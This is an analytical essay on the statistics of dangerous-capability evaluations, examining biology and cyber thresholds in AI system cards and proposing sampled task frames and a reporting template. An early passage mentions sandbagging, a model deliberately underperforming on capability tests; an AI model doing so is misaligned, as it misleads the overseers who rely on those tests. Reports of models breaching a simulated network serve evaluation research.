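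*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes measuring how similar two tasks are, and relying on a proxy only if it predicts performance on sufficiently similar tasks. Its example threshold is an R² above 0.25 on new data, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. That is a low bar for ruling out a capability, because a predictor that just meets it reduces the typical error by only 13% compared with always guessing the average. Many models could therefore fail the proxy and still do well at the real task, and a rule-out needs such cases to be very rare.

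The failures must also reflect a real lack of ability. The evaluators may not have tried hard enough, and Shah and colleagues note that a malicious user may put in much more effort than the evaluators did. A government could fine-tune a stolen or downloadable model on private collections of software flaws. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which is called sandbagging. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely for the models of the time, but that judgement doesn't carry over to much more capable ones. They recommend fine-tuning the model as a check and setting a conservative threshold in case the test misses some ability, though they admit that fine-tuning can fail if the example solutions are poor.

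Even a sound proxy only limits the success rate for a single attempt. If a model fails all 40 items, the upper bound for the superpopulation is about 7%. A model with a 7% chance of success against each target would have a 77% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. The evaluator therefore has to account for the likely number of attempts when setting the threshold.

The argument works only when a model fails the easy proxy. Once a model passes, as Claude Opus 4.5 did on several of its rule-out tests, the evaluator needs harder and more realistic tasks and has to show that they resemble what an attacker would do.

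## What do current safety reports say about their population?

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 is almost 200 pages long. The score and threshold are easy to find for most of its biology tests, but it is harder to work out which population a score describes. That requires the number of items, the number of runs per item, an interval and a statement of the tasks the result should cover.

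### Fourteen thresholds

The table lists these details for the threshold evaluations in two system cards, Anthropic's and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It leaves out Google's Gemini 4, two tests that OpenAI was retiring, and an older suite of research tasks that Anthropic no longer relies on. OpenAI's scores in brackets count every refusal as a success.

| Model | Evaluation | Items | Runs per item | Threshold | Score |
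|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Long virology tasks | 2 | Not given | Above 0.80 | 0.802 and 0.872 |
| Opus 5 | Virology questions with images | Not given | Not given | 22.1% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | Evading DNA screening | 10 pathogens | Not given | All 10 | 7 |
| Opus 5 | RNA prediction and design | 1 | 8 | 75th percentile of 57 people | Above it |
| Opus 5 | Predicting virus shells | 1,000 sequences | 8 | Score of a basic protein model | Above it |
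| Astra | Virology questions with images | 322 | Not given | 31% | 55.8% (63.1%) |
| Astra | Laboratory protocol questions | 108 | Not given | 54% | 41.4% (45.4%) |
| Astra | Tacit knowledge questions | 60 | Not given | 80% | 63.3% (90.0%) |
| Astra | Troubleshooting questions | 156, from 52 protocols | Not given | 36.4% | 48.4% (63.5%) |
| Astra | Predicting virus shells | 1,100 sequences | Not given | 0.600 | 0.528 |
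| Astra | Effects of changes to a protein | About half of 411 variants | Not given | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Astra | Virus entry into cells | 3 viruses, 35 receptor proteins | Not given | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Astra | Forecasting mutations | 1 laboratory system | Not given | 9.40 or lower | 12.58 |
| Astra | Debugging research experiments | 41 bugs | Not given | Not given | 78% |

Neither company's text gives an interval for any of these scores or names a wider population that the scores are meant to estimate. OpenAI knows how to report intervals, since it gives 95% intervals for Astra's resistance to jailbreaks in the same card.

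The omission hardly matters for some rows. The two companies appear to use the same virology questions, because both report an expert average of 22.1%. Anthropic uses that average as its threshold, while OpenAI uses the score of an expert at about the 80th percentile. Astra scores 25 points above the higher threshold, and with 322 questions, the interval for further questions of this kind extends only about five points either side.

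The laboratory protocol questions are a closer case. Astra stayed below the threshold of 54% on them, but OpenAI treated the model as having the capability because it was above the threshold on the other three tests for the lower of OpenAI's two biological capability levels. If each of the 108 questions had one run, the bracketed score of 45.4% would have a 95% interval of 36% to 55% for further questions of the same kind, which includes the threshold. The raw score, 41.36%, isn't a whole number of questions out of 108, so OpenAI probably averaged several runs or gave partial credit. Several runs would narrow the interval a little. On the 108 questions themselves, Astra is probably below the threshold.

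These thresholds also have sampling error. The threshold for the troubleshooting questions is the 80th percentile of 12 experts' scores. Even if OpenAI had drawn those experts at random from their profession, there would be a 7% chance that none of them was in the profession's top fifth. But the experts answered the same questions as the model, so part of the between-item variance cancels in the comparison if the same questions are hard for both.

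OpenAI reports that Astra is below the threshold on the debugging test but gives no figure for it in the text. Astra scored 78%, which corresponds to 32 of 41 bugs, and the Wilson interval for further bugs of the same kind runs from 63% to 88%. Without a figure for the threshold, a reader can't tell whether it lies inside that range.

The result closest to its threshold is Claude Opus 5's score of 0.802 on one of the long virology tasks, where the threshold was 0.80. For its biology tests, Anthropic reports the highest score among several versions of the model from different stages of training, to estimate the upper limit of the model's ability. If four versions were equally capable and each score had a standard error of three points, the highest of the four scores would be about three points too high on average. In a rule-out test this error is on the safe side, but neither the fixed-item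 nor the population error bar is right for the highest of several scores.

The two companies also reached opposite results on similar tests from one supplier, Dyno Therapeutics. The model has to predict whether altered virus shells, of a kind used in gene therapy, will assemble properly. Opus 5 passed Anthropic's threshold and Astra missed OpenAI's, but the thresholds were set differently. Anthropic's is the score from basic use of ESM-2, a freely available protein model. Astra easily beat basic use of ESM-2 on OpenAI's version, scoring 0.528 against 0.288. Astra also had 5,000 labelled examples to learn from, while Opus 5 had none in the condition that counted. The opposite results are therefore weak evidence about which model is better at this task.

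### Refusals and a flawed test

How refusals are scored can affect a result more than sampling error does. On the tacit knowledge questions, Astra scores 63% if refusals count as failures and 90% if they count as successes, and the threshold lies between the two. OpenAI uses the higher figure as a conservative upper bound. Kline and Masten apply the same reasoning in their method for untested items.

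SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested an early version of Astra, instead left out the refused questions. This assumes the model would have done as well on them as on the rest. On the virology questions, SecureBio's method gave 57.8%, between OpenAI's two figures.

A narrow error bar can mean little if the test is faulty, as one of the tests that OpenAI was retiring shows. For each of 43 protein targets, the model had to pick the one working protein from five similar candidates. Astra scored 0.0%, down from its predecessor's 7.6%. If each target counted as one independent item, a score of zero would put the upper bound for its score on further targets at about 7%, far below the threshold of 30%. But OpenAI had found faults in the test, including a variable name that let some versions of the model infer how many candidates were right, so it replaced the test instead of relying on the low score.

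### An interval that fits neither estimand

Anthropic publishes an interval for its main measure of progress in AI research, the Anthropic ECI, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. It gives Opus 5 an index of 162.1, with a 95% interval from 158.0 to 167.3, based on 40 benchmarks. Anthropic no longer relies on the research tasks that once supported its rule-outs, because recent models pass the thresholds on all but two of them.

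To calculate the interval, Anthropic fitted the index 100 times, each time to a random 80% of the benchmarks, and took the range that covers the middle 95% of the results. The finite population correction shows what this procedure measures. Suppose that the index were a simple average over N benchmarks with a variance of B between them. The variance of the average over a random 80% of them would be

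(1 − 0.8) × B/(0.8N) = 0.25 × B/N

The published interval describes how far the index on a random 80% of the benchmarks would typically be from the index on all 40. If the 40 benchmarks represent a superpopulation of benchmarks, the variance should be B/N, which is four times as large, and the interval should be twice as wide, from about 154 to 172. If the target is the index on these 40 benchmarks, Anthropic has already run them all, so the interval should reflect only random variation between runs.

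The factor of two is approximate, because the index comes from a statistical model fitted to many AI models, not from a simple average. Rescaling the interval would correct the problem, but Anthropic doesn't mention doing so. Its conclusion that Opus 5 can't be distinguished from Claude Mythos 5, at 161.3, would hold with a wider interval. The finding that Opus 5 lies above the historical trend is less secure, and Anthropic calls the picture inconclusive.

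### Claims about tasks outside the test

Both companies make some claims about a wider range of tasks, but in words rather than numbers. Anthropic describes its RNA and virus-shell tests as early indicators, where passing is necessary but not sufficient for the ability to design new biological sequences. This is the argument from an easier task, and it no longer applies to Opus 5 because the model passed both tests. Anthropic is not confident that differences between models on the DNA screening test would carry over to comparable real-world tasks.

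OpenAI uses the easier-task argument for its test of changes to a protein. Because the task is more constrained than designing something new, low performance may indicate that a model lacks the more dangerous ability. Astra scored below the threshold on this test, so the argument can be applied to it. The threshold is preliminary, and OpenAI set it after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

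OpenAI's cyber tests have the most clearly described population. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in a browser component, but OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of them in training. OpenAI therefore built a second set from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Outsiders can use these dates to see which flaws could have been included, though they would also need to know how OpenAI chose among them.

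Neither card's text gives a numerical threshold for a cyber test, but the choice of population still affects how to read the scores. In Anthropic's test on the Firefox browser, Opus 5 got five runs at each of 50 categories of crash and produced a working exploit in 131 of the 250 runs, or 52%. A confidence interval that treats the 250 runs as independent extends six percentage points either side of that rate. An interval for the success rate on further categories of crash could extend as much as 14 points either side, depending on how consistent the model's results are within a category.

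Anthropic settled one of its decisions about Opus 5 with much less evidence than any of these tests provides. The model did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated biology tests, but Anthropic judged it weaker at the work behind a novel weapon, partly because of an experiment in which each model planned a 24-hour protein-design project by itself. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs in its one run. An early version of Opus 5 was run twice, at different effort settings, and delivered 17 unranked designs in one run and nothing in the other.

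If both models were equally likely to complete such a project and only one of the three runs succeeded, the successful run would be Mythos 5's a third of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't done these experiments at scale, and it also relied on observing the model's behavior, such as Opus 5 repeatedly getting stuck checking its own work. Such observations can provide information that a count of three runs can't, but they come from one project, and nobody knows how typical it is.

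### Twelve successes on one network

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published an extreme example, with many runs on a single item, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network is meant to test whether a model can find and exploit a way into a network whose design has passed a security review and that has no deliberately planted weakness.

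Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI explains in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that it had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the public versions. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

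Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence that this network usually succeeds under these conditions. A model with a 78% chance of success per run would succeed 12 times in a row only one time in twenty, so 78% is a 95% lower confidence bound on the network's success rate.

The test provides only one observation about other networks. The usual estimate of variance between networks is undefined for a single network, because it divides the sum of squared deviations by n − 1 and both are zero. One result is still enough to calculate a bound on the share of networks of this kind that the model can reliably break into. Suppose this share is p and AISI had drawn its network at random. The chance of a success would then be p, so a success excludes only values of p below 5%, at 95% confidence. Raising this lower bound to 78% would take successes on 12 networks, however many runs each one had.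 The failure of GPT-5.6 Sol is equally weak evidence in the other direction, because a model that could break into 95% of such networks would still have a 5% chance of being tested on one it couldn't.

In AISI's tests of an early version of Claude Opus 5, whose results Anthropic reproduces in its system card, success varied widely between networks. The model completed the attack in eight of ten attempts on a small, weakly defended company network, but never on a similar network with basic defences or on a simulated industrial control system. The three success rates average 27%, with a standard error of 27 points. AISI designed the networks to differ, so they aren't a random sample, but ten runs on one of them would have been a poor guide to the others.

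Models also differ in which networks they complete. AISI found Mythos Preview and the later Mythos 5 similar overall, but Mythos Preview completed the industrial network in three of ten attempts, while Mythos 5 never completed it.

AISI judged Opus 5 capable of attacking small company networks with weak security once it has access to them, and drew no strong conclusion about industrial systems. AISI thus described in words the population its judgment covers, which is much narrower than company networks in general.

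In an earlier chart of progress on the weakly defended network, AISI used shading to show the range from each model's worst run to its best. Such a range reflects only variation between runs. It tends to widen with more runs, whereas a confidence interval narrows, so the band for a model with five runs isn't comparable to the band for one with ten.

Whether one network is enough depends on the claim. A model reaches Critical, OpenAI's highest cyber capability level, if it can either develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. The first criterion is about a population, and success on one simulated network is little evidence of success on many real systems. The second is closer to a claim that the model can do something at all,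 and repeated success on one hardened network supports it well. Before Astra's release, OpenAI had announced that it could not rule out the Critical level and had strengthened its security, as a rule-out rule requires. According to Constantin, AISI considers its results to support OpenAI's later conclusion that both models are at that level.

Results on other hardened targets were mixed. The security company Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. But OpenAI's own experts saw the model compromise a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In Irregular's tests, Astra also failed all seven challenges in the hardest category, Elite. A model that can solve 35% of such challenges could still fail all seven.

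Difficulty labels are an unreliable guide here too. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's success rate was 63% on Easy challenges, 30% on Medium and 39% on Hard. Extrapolating the drop from Easy to Medium would have given a far too low prediction for Hard.

### Outside reviews

The experts who judge a model are also a sample. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel chemical or biological weapon, and this conclusion depended heavily on specialists who tried the model. There may have been fewer than ten, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Even if all three agreed that the model fell short, as many as 63% of comparable specialists could disagree. Anthropic gave outside testers a near-final version of the model to study other risks, but disclosed no outside assessment of this risk.

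METR, an independent evaluator, examined a different claim, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, more than because of any safeguards or alignment training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR's judgment that the risk was low therefore depends heavily on the evidence for those limits and on which tasks that evidence covers.

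A second METR review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), used internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR limited this estimate to well-specified tasks. Stating that population is useful because much of research consists of deciding what the task should be. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

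Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. In July, it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. Anthropic's policy allows this decision because the threshold applies whether the speed-up is observed or expected. In Deming's terms, the decision is purely analytic because it concerns models that don't exist yet, so no interval around a current model's score could have settled it.

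### Does the threshold decide anything?

Official guidance already calls for some of the missing information. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers' evaluations should be internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. External validity means the results hold outside the test, so a developer can hardly argue for it without naming the tasks the results should hold for. NIST's draft guidance on benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, recommends that evaluators define the purpose of an evaluation and quantify the uncertainty in its results.

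Developers can reply that a threshold only informs expert judgement. OpenAI calls its thresholds "indicative". The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations used to assess each capability level from "additional informational assessments", so readers can at least see which scores were meant to count. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a holistic assessment that starts with early-warning tests and ends with an explicit decision about whether the risk is acceptable. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, an older model than Gemini 4, Google DeepMind calls its estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because there is little historical data, and uses them mainly to prioritise scenarios. A precise error bar on a test score would not remove that uncertainty.

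Judgement can also draw on better evidence than a benchmark. Anthropic's main stated reason for placing Opus 5 below its AI research threshold is that staff had used the model extensively in their own work, and it did not seem close to replacing them. The threshold is about this kind of work, so these tasks are probably more relevant than any set of test items. But staff choose which tasks to give the model, so the tasks are not a random sample. Staff may stop giving it tasks at which it has failed, which would make it look more capable than it is. They may also never try it on tasks that it could do.

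Experts still need error bars when they use their judgement. An expert weighing a score of 45% against a threshold of 54% needs to know whether another set of questions could easily have produced 54%. Neither the company's experts nor an outside reviewer can work this out without the number of runs and the results for each item.

A better defence is that the exact score matters little when the protections are in place anyway, as they were for Claude Opus 4.5. This covers Opus 5 for known weapons, because Anthropic assumes that the model has the dangerous capability and protects it accordingly. OpenAI does the same with Astra. The defence does not cover novel weapons, because Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was below that threshold, and the evidence that distinguished it from Mythos 5 included those three runs of a single project.

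## How can an evaluation be built so that its population is real?

If an evaluator lists the tasks, or writes a program that can generate them, before drawing test items at random, they can say exactly which tasks the score covers. The error bar then reflects a random draw that actually took place. The evaluator still has to argue that the list fairly represents what attackers would do, but critics can read it and object to particular entries, which they can't do with an imaginary population.

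### From a threat model to a list of tasks

The list starts with the threat model, broken into pathways and steps. OpenAI tests its models on five stages of creating a biological threat, from ideation to release, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises the company for not publishing the details of its risk models. For cyberattacks, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) assembles a "basket" of representative attack chains from over 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in attacks and from incident data provided by Google's security teams. It then looks for bottlenecks, the stages attackers find hardest, because AI help could matter most there.

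A basket like this shows which steps to test and gives some evidence of how common each one is. But every step can take many concrete forms, so the evaluator also needs a sampling frame for each. Suppose the feared harm is an attack on a power company. The frame for using known flaws could be the 160 catalogued flaws in software that such companies run. The frame for moving through a network could be 64 test networks, which a program builds by combining four layouts, four security products and four levels of staff access. The frame for finding new flaws could be the latest versions of 32 programs.

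The evaluator has to freeze these lists before drawing from them. To check its automatic graders against human readers, *EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, froze a list of 1,440 scored outputs, then drew 240 at random within groups defined by type of work, difficulty and score. Cases with missing files stayed on the list because grading errors matter most there. By contrast, Zhou and colleagues used the 99 newest free coding problems. They say the nearest population they could define is the free problems released in one period, and that they did not draw at random even from that.

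Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, argue for selecting items at random rather than relying on an expert to pick them. They took a set of conversations in which users had rated every answer, and sampled the rejected answers at about twice the rate of the others. The resulting bias did not shrink as the sample grew, which is an instance of Meng's Big Data Paradox. They also cite a comparison of methods that choose questions using older models' results. None consistently beat a random subset when the new model was more accurate than the old ones, and dangerous capability evaluations usually test such a model.

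Many benchmark developers reuse existing exams, so their questions reflect the exam writers' constraints as well. Bean and colleagues give the example of an exam taken without calculators, whose writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy.

### Three strata and 48 tasks

Each of the power company's three lists is a stratum. The evaluator puts each list in random order, takes the first 16 tasks for the test and keeps the next 16 as an unused reserve. The model gets five runs at each of the 48 test tasks, with these invented results:

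| Pathway | Tasks on the list | Assumed share of attacks | Model's average | Between-item variance | Within-item variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a known flaw | 160 | 60% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Moving through a network | 64 | 30% | 30% | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Finding a new flaw | 32 | 10% | 10% | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The estimate weights each pathway's average by its share of attacks: 0.6 × 60% + 0.3 × 30% + 0.1 × 10% = 46%. The plain average over the 48 tasks is 33%, because the test has as many tasks from the rarest pathway as from the most common one. The shares come from the threat model, not from the lengths of the lists, because a long list of flaws doesn't mean that attackers use them often.

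If s is a stratum's share, the variance of the estimate is the sum over the strata of

s² × [(1 − n/N) × B/n + W/(nK)]

The known flaws contribute 0.00423 to the variance, the networks 0.00073 and the new flaws 0.00002. The standard error is the square root of the total, or 7.1 points, so the 95% interval runs from 32% to 60%. For the 48 tasks alone, the standard error is 1.5 points and the interval is 43% to 49%. If the threshold is 50%, the model is below it on the test tasks but may not be below it across the lists.

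Drawing tasks in proportion to the shares (29, 14 and 5) would cut the standard error for the lists to 5.6 points, but raise the standard error for new flaws alone from 4.7 points to 10.6. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) explains that equal numbers are the standard choice when every stratum needs similar precision. Equal numbers seem better for a dangerous capability, because an attacker may pick whichever pathway the model is best at.

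The evaluator should fix the shares before seeing any scores. Kumar and Saminathan (2026), in *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing*, compared programs that decide which language model should handle a task. One program outscored another by 68% to 30% on one benchmark but trailed it by 81% to 83% on a second. They prove that no single ranking can agree with both benchmarks when the order reverses like this, so an overall ranking depends on weights that somebody has to declare. The same applies to judging which of two models is more dangerous. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) describes two options, pooling the data for one declared mix or keeping separate guarantees for each stratum so that others can reweight and audit them. Publishing the results for each pathway lets readers who disagree with the 60% use their own figure.

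If the first result is unclear, as it is here, running the reserve would reduce the standard error for the lists to about 4.6 points, provided the evaluator planned this second stage in advance. Alternatively, the evaluator can use the reserve to check whether the test tasks have leaked. Both sets are random draws from the same lists, so a later model that scores much higher on the used tasks than on the reserve was probably exposed to them. With 48 tasks in each set, however, the gap in the weighted score would have to exceed about 21 points to be distinguishable from chance, so this check can detect only severe leaks.

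### Which conditions are fixed and which are random?

A score also depends on who graded the answers and how the evaluator worded the instructions. Generalizability theory, long used in educational testing, treats each such condition as a facet of the measurement. A facet is fixed if the claim covers only the conditions in the test, and random if they stand for others that the evaluator would have accepted equally. For a capability test, the choices are:

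| Facet | If fixed, the claim covers | If random, the claim also covers |
|---|---|---|
| Items | These items | Further items from the same frames |
| Task families | These families | Other families of task |
| Graders | These graders' verdicts | Verdicts by other qualified graders |
| Prompts and tools | This set-up | Other set-ups of the same kind |

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows how much the choice can matter, using simulated data in which three language models grade 120 pieces of writing. Each model grades every piece five times with each of four wordings of the instructions. Repeated runs with the same model and wording agree closely, with a reliability of 0.91 to 0.94. But if the wording and the model also count as sources of error, the reliability of a single grade is 0.74. Five runs raise it only to 0.78, whereas four runs spread over two models and two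 wordings raise it to 0.88.

In the design that uses all three models and four wordings once each, treating the models as fixed raises the reliability from 0.93 to 0.98 without new data. Kishore considers this legitimate only if the claim is narrowed to the judgments of this particular panel of models.

Those coefficients measure how well the grades distinguish between pieces of writing. Deciding whether one AI model crosses a threshold requires the error in its absolute score, including anything that moves the whole score up or down. Suppose that switching between acceptable prompts typically moves the score of the invented model from earlier by four points. With 40 items and one prompt, the population standard error is 7.6 points if prompts are treated as fixed and √(7.6² + 4²), or 8.6, if they are treated as random. Ten times as many items would reduce the first figure to 2.4 points but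 the second only to 4.7, because every item shares the same prompt. Running all the items with each of four prompts would reduce the prompt's contribution to the error from four points to two.

An average over prompts may be the wrong target, since an attacker will keep whichever prompt works best. In that case, it is better for evaluators to use only the strongest set-up they can find and report that they did. The result then applies to the model together with that set-up because, as Stanford AIMS Lab notes, an estimate of a model's ability partly reflects the software around it.

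Calling a facet random doesn't make it a random sample. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats its tasks and graders as random because it considers them representative of larger universes. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) does the same with three families of prompts. This makes the intended claim clear, but it doesn't answer the objection that the populations are imaginary. An evaluator who wants a real population of prompts could write 20 acceptable wordings and draw four at random.

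The method also cannot detect an error that all the graders share. Kishore built a preference for longer answers into the simulated AI grades, and none of the usual measures of reliability or agreement with humans revealed it. It appeared only when answer length was compared directly with the gap between AI and human grades. Britain's AI Security Institute reports that real automated graders can favour longer outputs and outputs from their own family of models. It proposes a statistical model that assesses the grader and the tested model together.

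### A model of ability and difficulty

NIST recommends that evaluators consider a generalized linear mixed model, which is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. Its simplest form is

log-odds of success = the model's ability − the item's difficulty

The log-odds of a probability p are x = log(p/(1 − p)), and the logistic link function, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns them back into a probability. Here x is ability minus difficulty. The model succeeds half the time if its ability equals the difficulty, 88% of the time if its ability is two units higher, and 12% of the time if it is two units lower. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) discusses this equation as the Rasch model, which psychologists use for human exams.

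The mixed model adds the assumption that the items' difficulties are random draws from a bell curve, whose standard deviation the evaluator estimates. The population score is the average chance of success over that curve. If the tested model's ability is one unit above the average difficulty and the standard deviation is three units, its chance of success on an item of average difficulty is 73%. Its population score is only about 62%, because harder items lower the average by more than easier ones raise it.

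This method narrows the interval for generalized accuracy, estimates each item's difficulty, and splits the variance into between-item and within-item parts. Results from many models help estimate the difficulty of each item in the test, but they can't show whether the 40 items as a group are harder than the rest of the population, because every model attempted the same 40.

The equation assumes that a single ability explains the results, that items have the same order of difficulty for every model, and that successes on different items are otherwise independent. An evaluator can check much of this by looking for items on which stronger models do worse, or families whose results are still correlated after allowing for difficulty. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, treat an item whose results barely correlate with the rest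 of the test as a warning sign, since its answer key may be wrong or its text may have leaked. The evaluator can also simulate results from the fitted model and compare them with the real ones. None of these checks shows that the untested items come from the same bell curve, so random selection still matters.

A bell curve of item difficulty fits badly when a model always solves some items and never solves others. The invented model from earlier has a success rate between 5% and 95% on only a tenth of its 40 items. A bell curve would need a standard deviation of about 23 units to match that. A standard deviation of 50 would fit the data about as well, because an item solved in all ten runs could have any very low difficulty.

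Even with a good fit, a few items give only an imprecise estimate of how much items vary. If the values follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for their standard deviation runs from 0.82 to 1.28 times the estimate with 40 items, from 0.66 to 2.04 times with eight task families, and from 0.5 to 6.3 times with three graders. In Kishore's example, the estimated variance between the three AI graders' average severity was 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The LeetCode data have more problems, but for one model that Zhou and colleagues tested, the interval for the between-item variance still ran from 0.054 to 0.124.

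### Adding prior assumptions

Hierarchical Bayesian models use the same kind of equation and add a prior distribution for every unknown, including the variances. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) developed a version at the AI Security Institute for tests with few data points. An ordinary mixed model often uses a single best estimate of the variance between items. The Bayesian version averages over all plausible values, which usually widens the interval when there are few items. It also gives the probability that the score is above a threshold, which helps when the score is close to the threshold. Luettgau and colleagues give the example of scores of 24.9% and 25.1% against a threshold of 25%.

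On the 165 GAIA tasks, models usually passed all ten attempts at a task or failed all ten. To account for this, Luettgau and colleagues used a beta-binomial model, in which each task has its own success rate, drawn from a distribution that can concentrate near 0% and 100%. To choose between this and a simpler model, they recommend WAIC, a measure of how well a model should predict new data. They also simulate results from the prior alone to see whether it makes sense, and check that several separate runs of the fitting program agree. Agreement shows that the program has solved the model's equations, but the model may still describe the tasks poorly.

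The priors matter most when data are scarce. One model in *HiBayES* assumes that the standard deviation between subject areas is almost certainly below 0.2 units, or about five percentage points for a success rate near 50%. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, scored 47% in coding and 84% in reasoning. With 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, the data outweighed the prior, but a few dozen questions might not have.

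In that example, the plain average over all questions is about 78% because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical estimate is midway between the two subjects, which Luettgau and colleagues consider the intuitive answer. But it weights the subjects equally, so it describes a population that is half coding and half reasoning. An evaluator with a threat model should instead weight each subject by its share in the threat model.

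These models also pull the estimate for a small group towards the others, which can hide the pathway that matters. Suppose a model scores 60% on a pathway with few items, with a standard error of 15 points, and averages 20% elsewhere. If the estimated standard deviation between pathways is 10 points, the 60% result gets a weight of 10²/(10² + 15²), or 0.31, and the estimate falls to 32%. This smoothing reduces error on average if the pathways are alike. Kawano and colleagues found that it improved estimates on both of their datasets, but they warn that its assumptions matter most in the smallest groups. A safety evaluator should therefore also report the unsmoothed 60% and run more items on that pathway.

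### More items or more runs?

A fixed budget has to cover both writing items and running them. If an item costs c to write and check and a run costs r, a test with n items and K runs of each costs n(c + Kr). The variance around the population score is (B + W/K)/n. Multiplying the two gives

Bc + Wr + KBr + Wc/K

Only the last two terms depend on K, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. That gives the best number of runs per item, as in the earlier formula of Zhou and colleagues:

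K = √[(W/B) × (c/r)]

The same answer applies to a random draw from a finite list, because the finite population correction subtracts B/N, which doesn't depend on n or K.

Suppose that an item costs $2,000, a run costs $40 and the budget is $100,000. For the earlier invented model, W/B is 0.11 and the best number is 2.4 runs. For a model with the same score but half of its variance within items, W/B is 1 and the best number is 7.1. The budget allows these standard errors for the population score:

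| Runs per item | Items the budget allows | Invented model | Half of the variance within items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 7.2 points | 7.1 points |
| 2 | 48 | 7.0 points | 6.2 points |
| 7 | 43 | 7.3 points | 5.7 points |
| 10 | 41 | 7.5 points | 5.8 points |
| 50 | 25 | 9.5 points | 7.1 points |

The exact number of runs per problem hardly matters near the best value. Zhou and colleagues found the same for LeetCode problems, where five runs are best if a new problem costs about 88 times as much as a run. If problems were ten times more expensive than that, using five runs instead of 16 would widen the interval by only 1.3%. A small pilot can provide estimates of W and B. The formula is for the average score, and an evaluator looking for rare successes needs many more runs.

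### What a frame cannot fix

A published list of tasks can end up in training data. NIST started a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data kept from their developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But secrecy makes a test harder to check, and Jiang, Zhang and colleagues want evaluators to release every item and its results. As a compromise, evaluators could publish the rules for building the lists, the number of tasks in each and the anonymous results, while an outside body keeps the tasks and makes the random draw.

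Some tasks are too dangerous to run or even write down, and weighting can't make up for their absence. The evaluator can still state how much the missing tasks could change the score. For example, if nobody could safely test the pathway of finding new flaws, the other two pathways would contribute 45 percentage points and the missing one between zero and ten. The score would then be between 45% and 55%, even without sampling error.

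If experts also have too little time to grade every answer, they can grade a random subset while an automatic grader scores them all. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) calculate the benefit in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*. If experts grade 20% of the answers and the automatic scores explain 60% of the variation in their grades, the estimate is as precise as with 1.9 times as many expert grades. On eight ordinary benchmarks, the measured gains ranged from 2.7 to 11 times. No similar method can replace expert judgement about the shares of attacks.

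Threats also change after the evaluator freezes the lists. New software and attack methods require new tasks, and perhaps a new stratum, but a changed list defines a different population. Stanford AIMS Lab describes this problem in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that keeps growing. Older models attempted only 713 or 880 of its 1,055 problems, and the missing results are not random because they depend on when each model was tested. An evaluator who updates a frame should therefore date each version and run some models on both the old and new versions.

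### A reporting template

For the 48-task test, the essential information fits in a short table:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target population | 256 listed tasks in three pathways, weighted 60%, 30% and 10% by assumed share of attacks; lists frozen before the draw |
| How items were chosen | 16 at random from each list, with 16 more from each in reserve; no exclusions |
| Conditions held fixed | One set of prompts and tools, one automatic grader, five runs per task |
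| Score | 46% weighted; 60%, 30% and 10% by pathway |
| 95% interval for the 48 tasks | 43% to 49% |
| 95% interval for the 256 tasks | 32% to 60% |
| Between-item variance, by pathway | 0.20, 0.16 and 0.06 |
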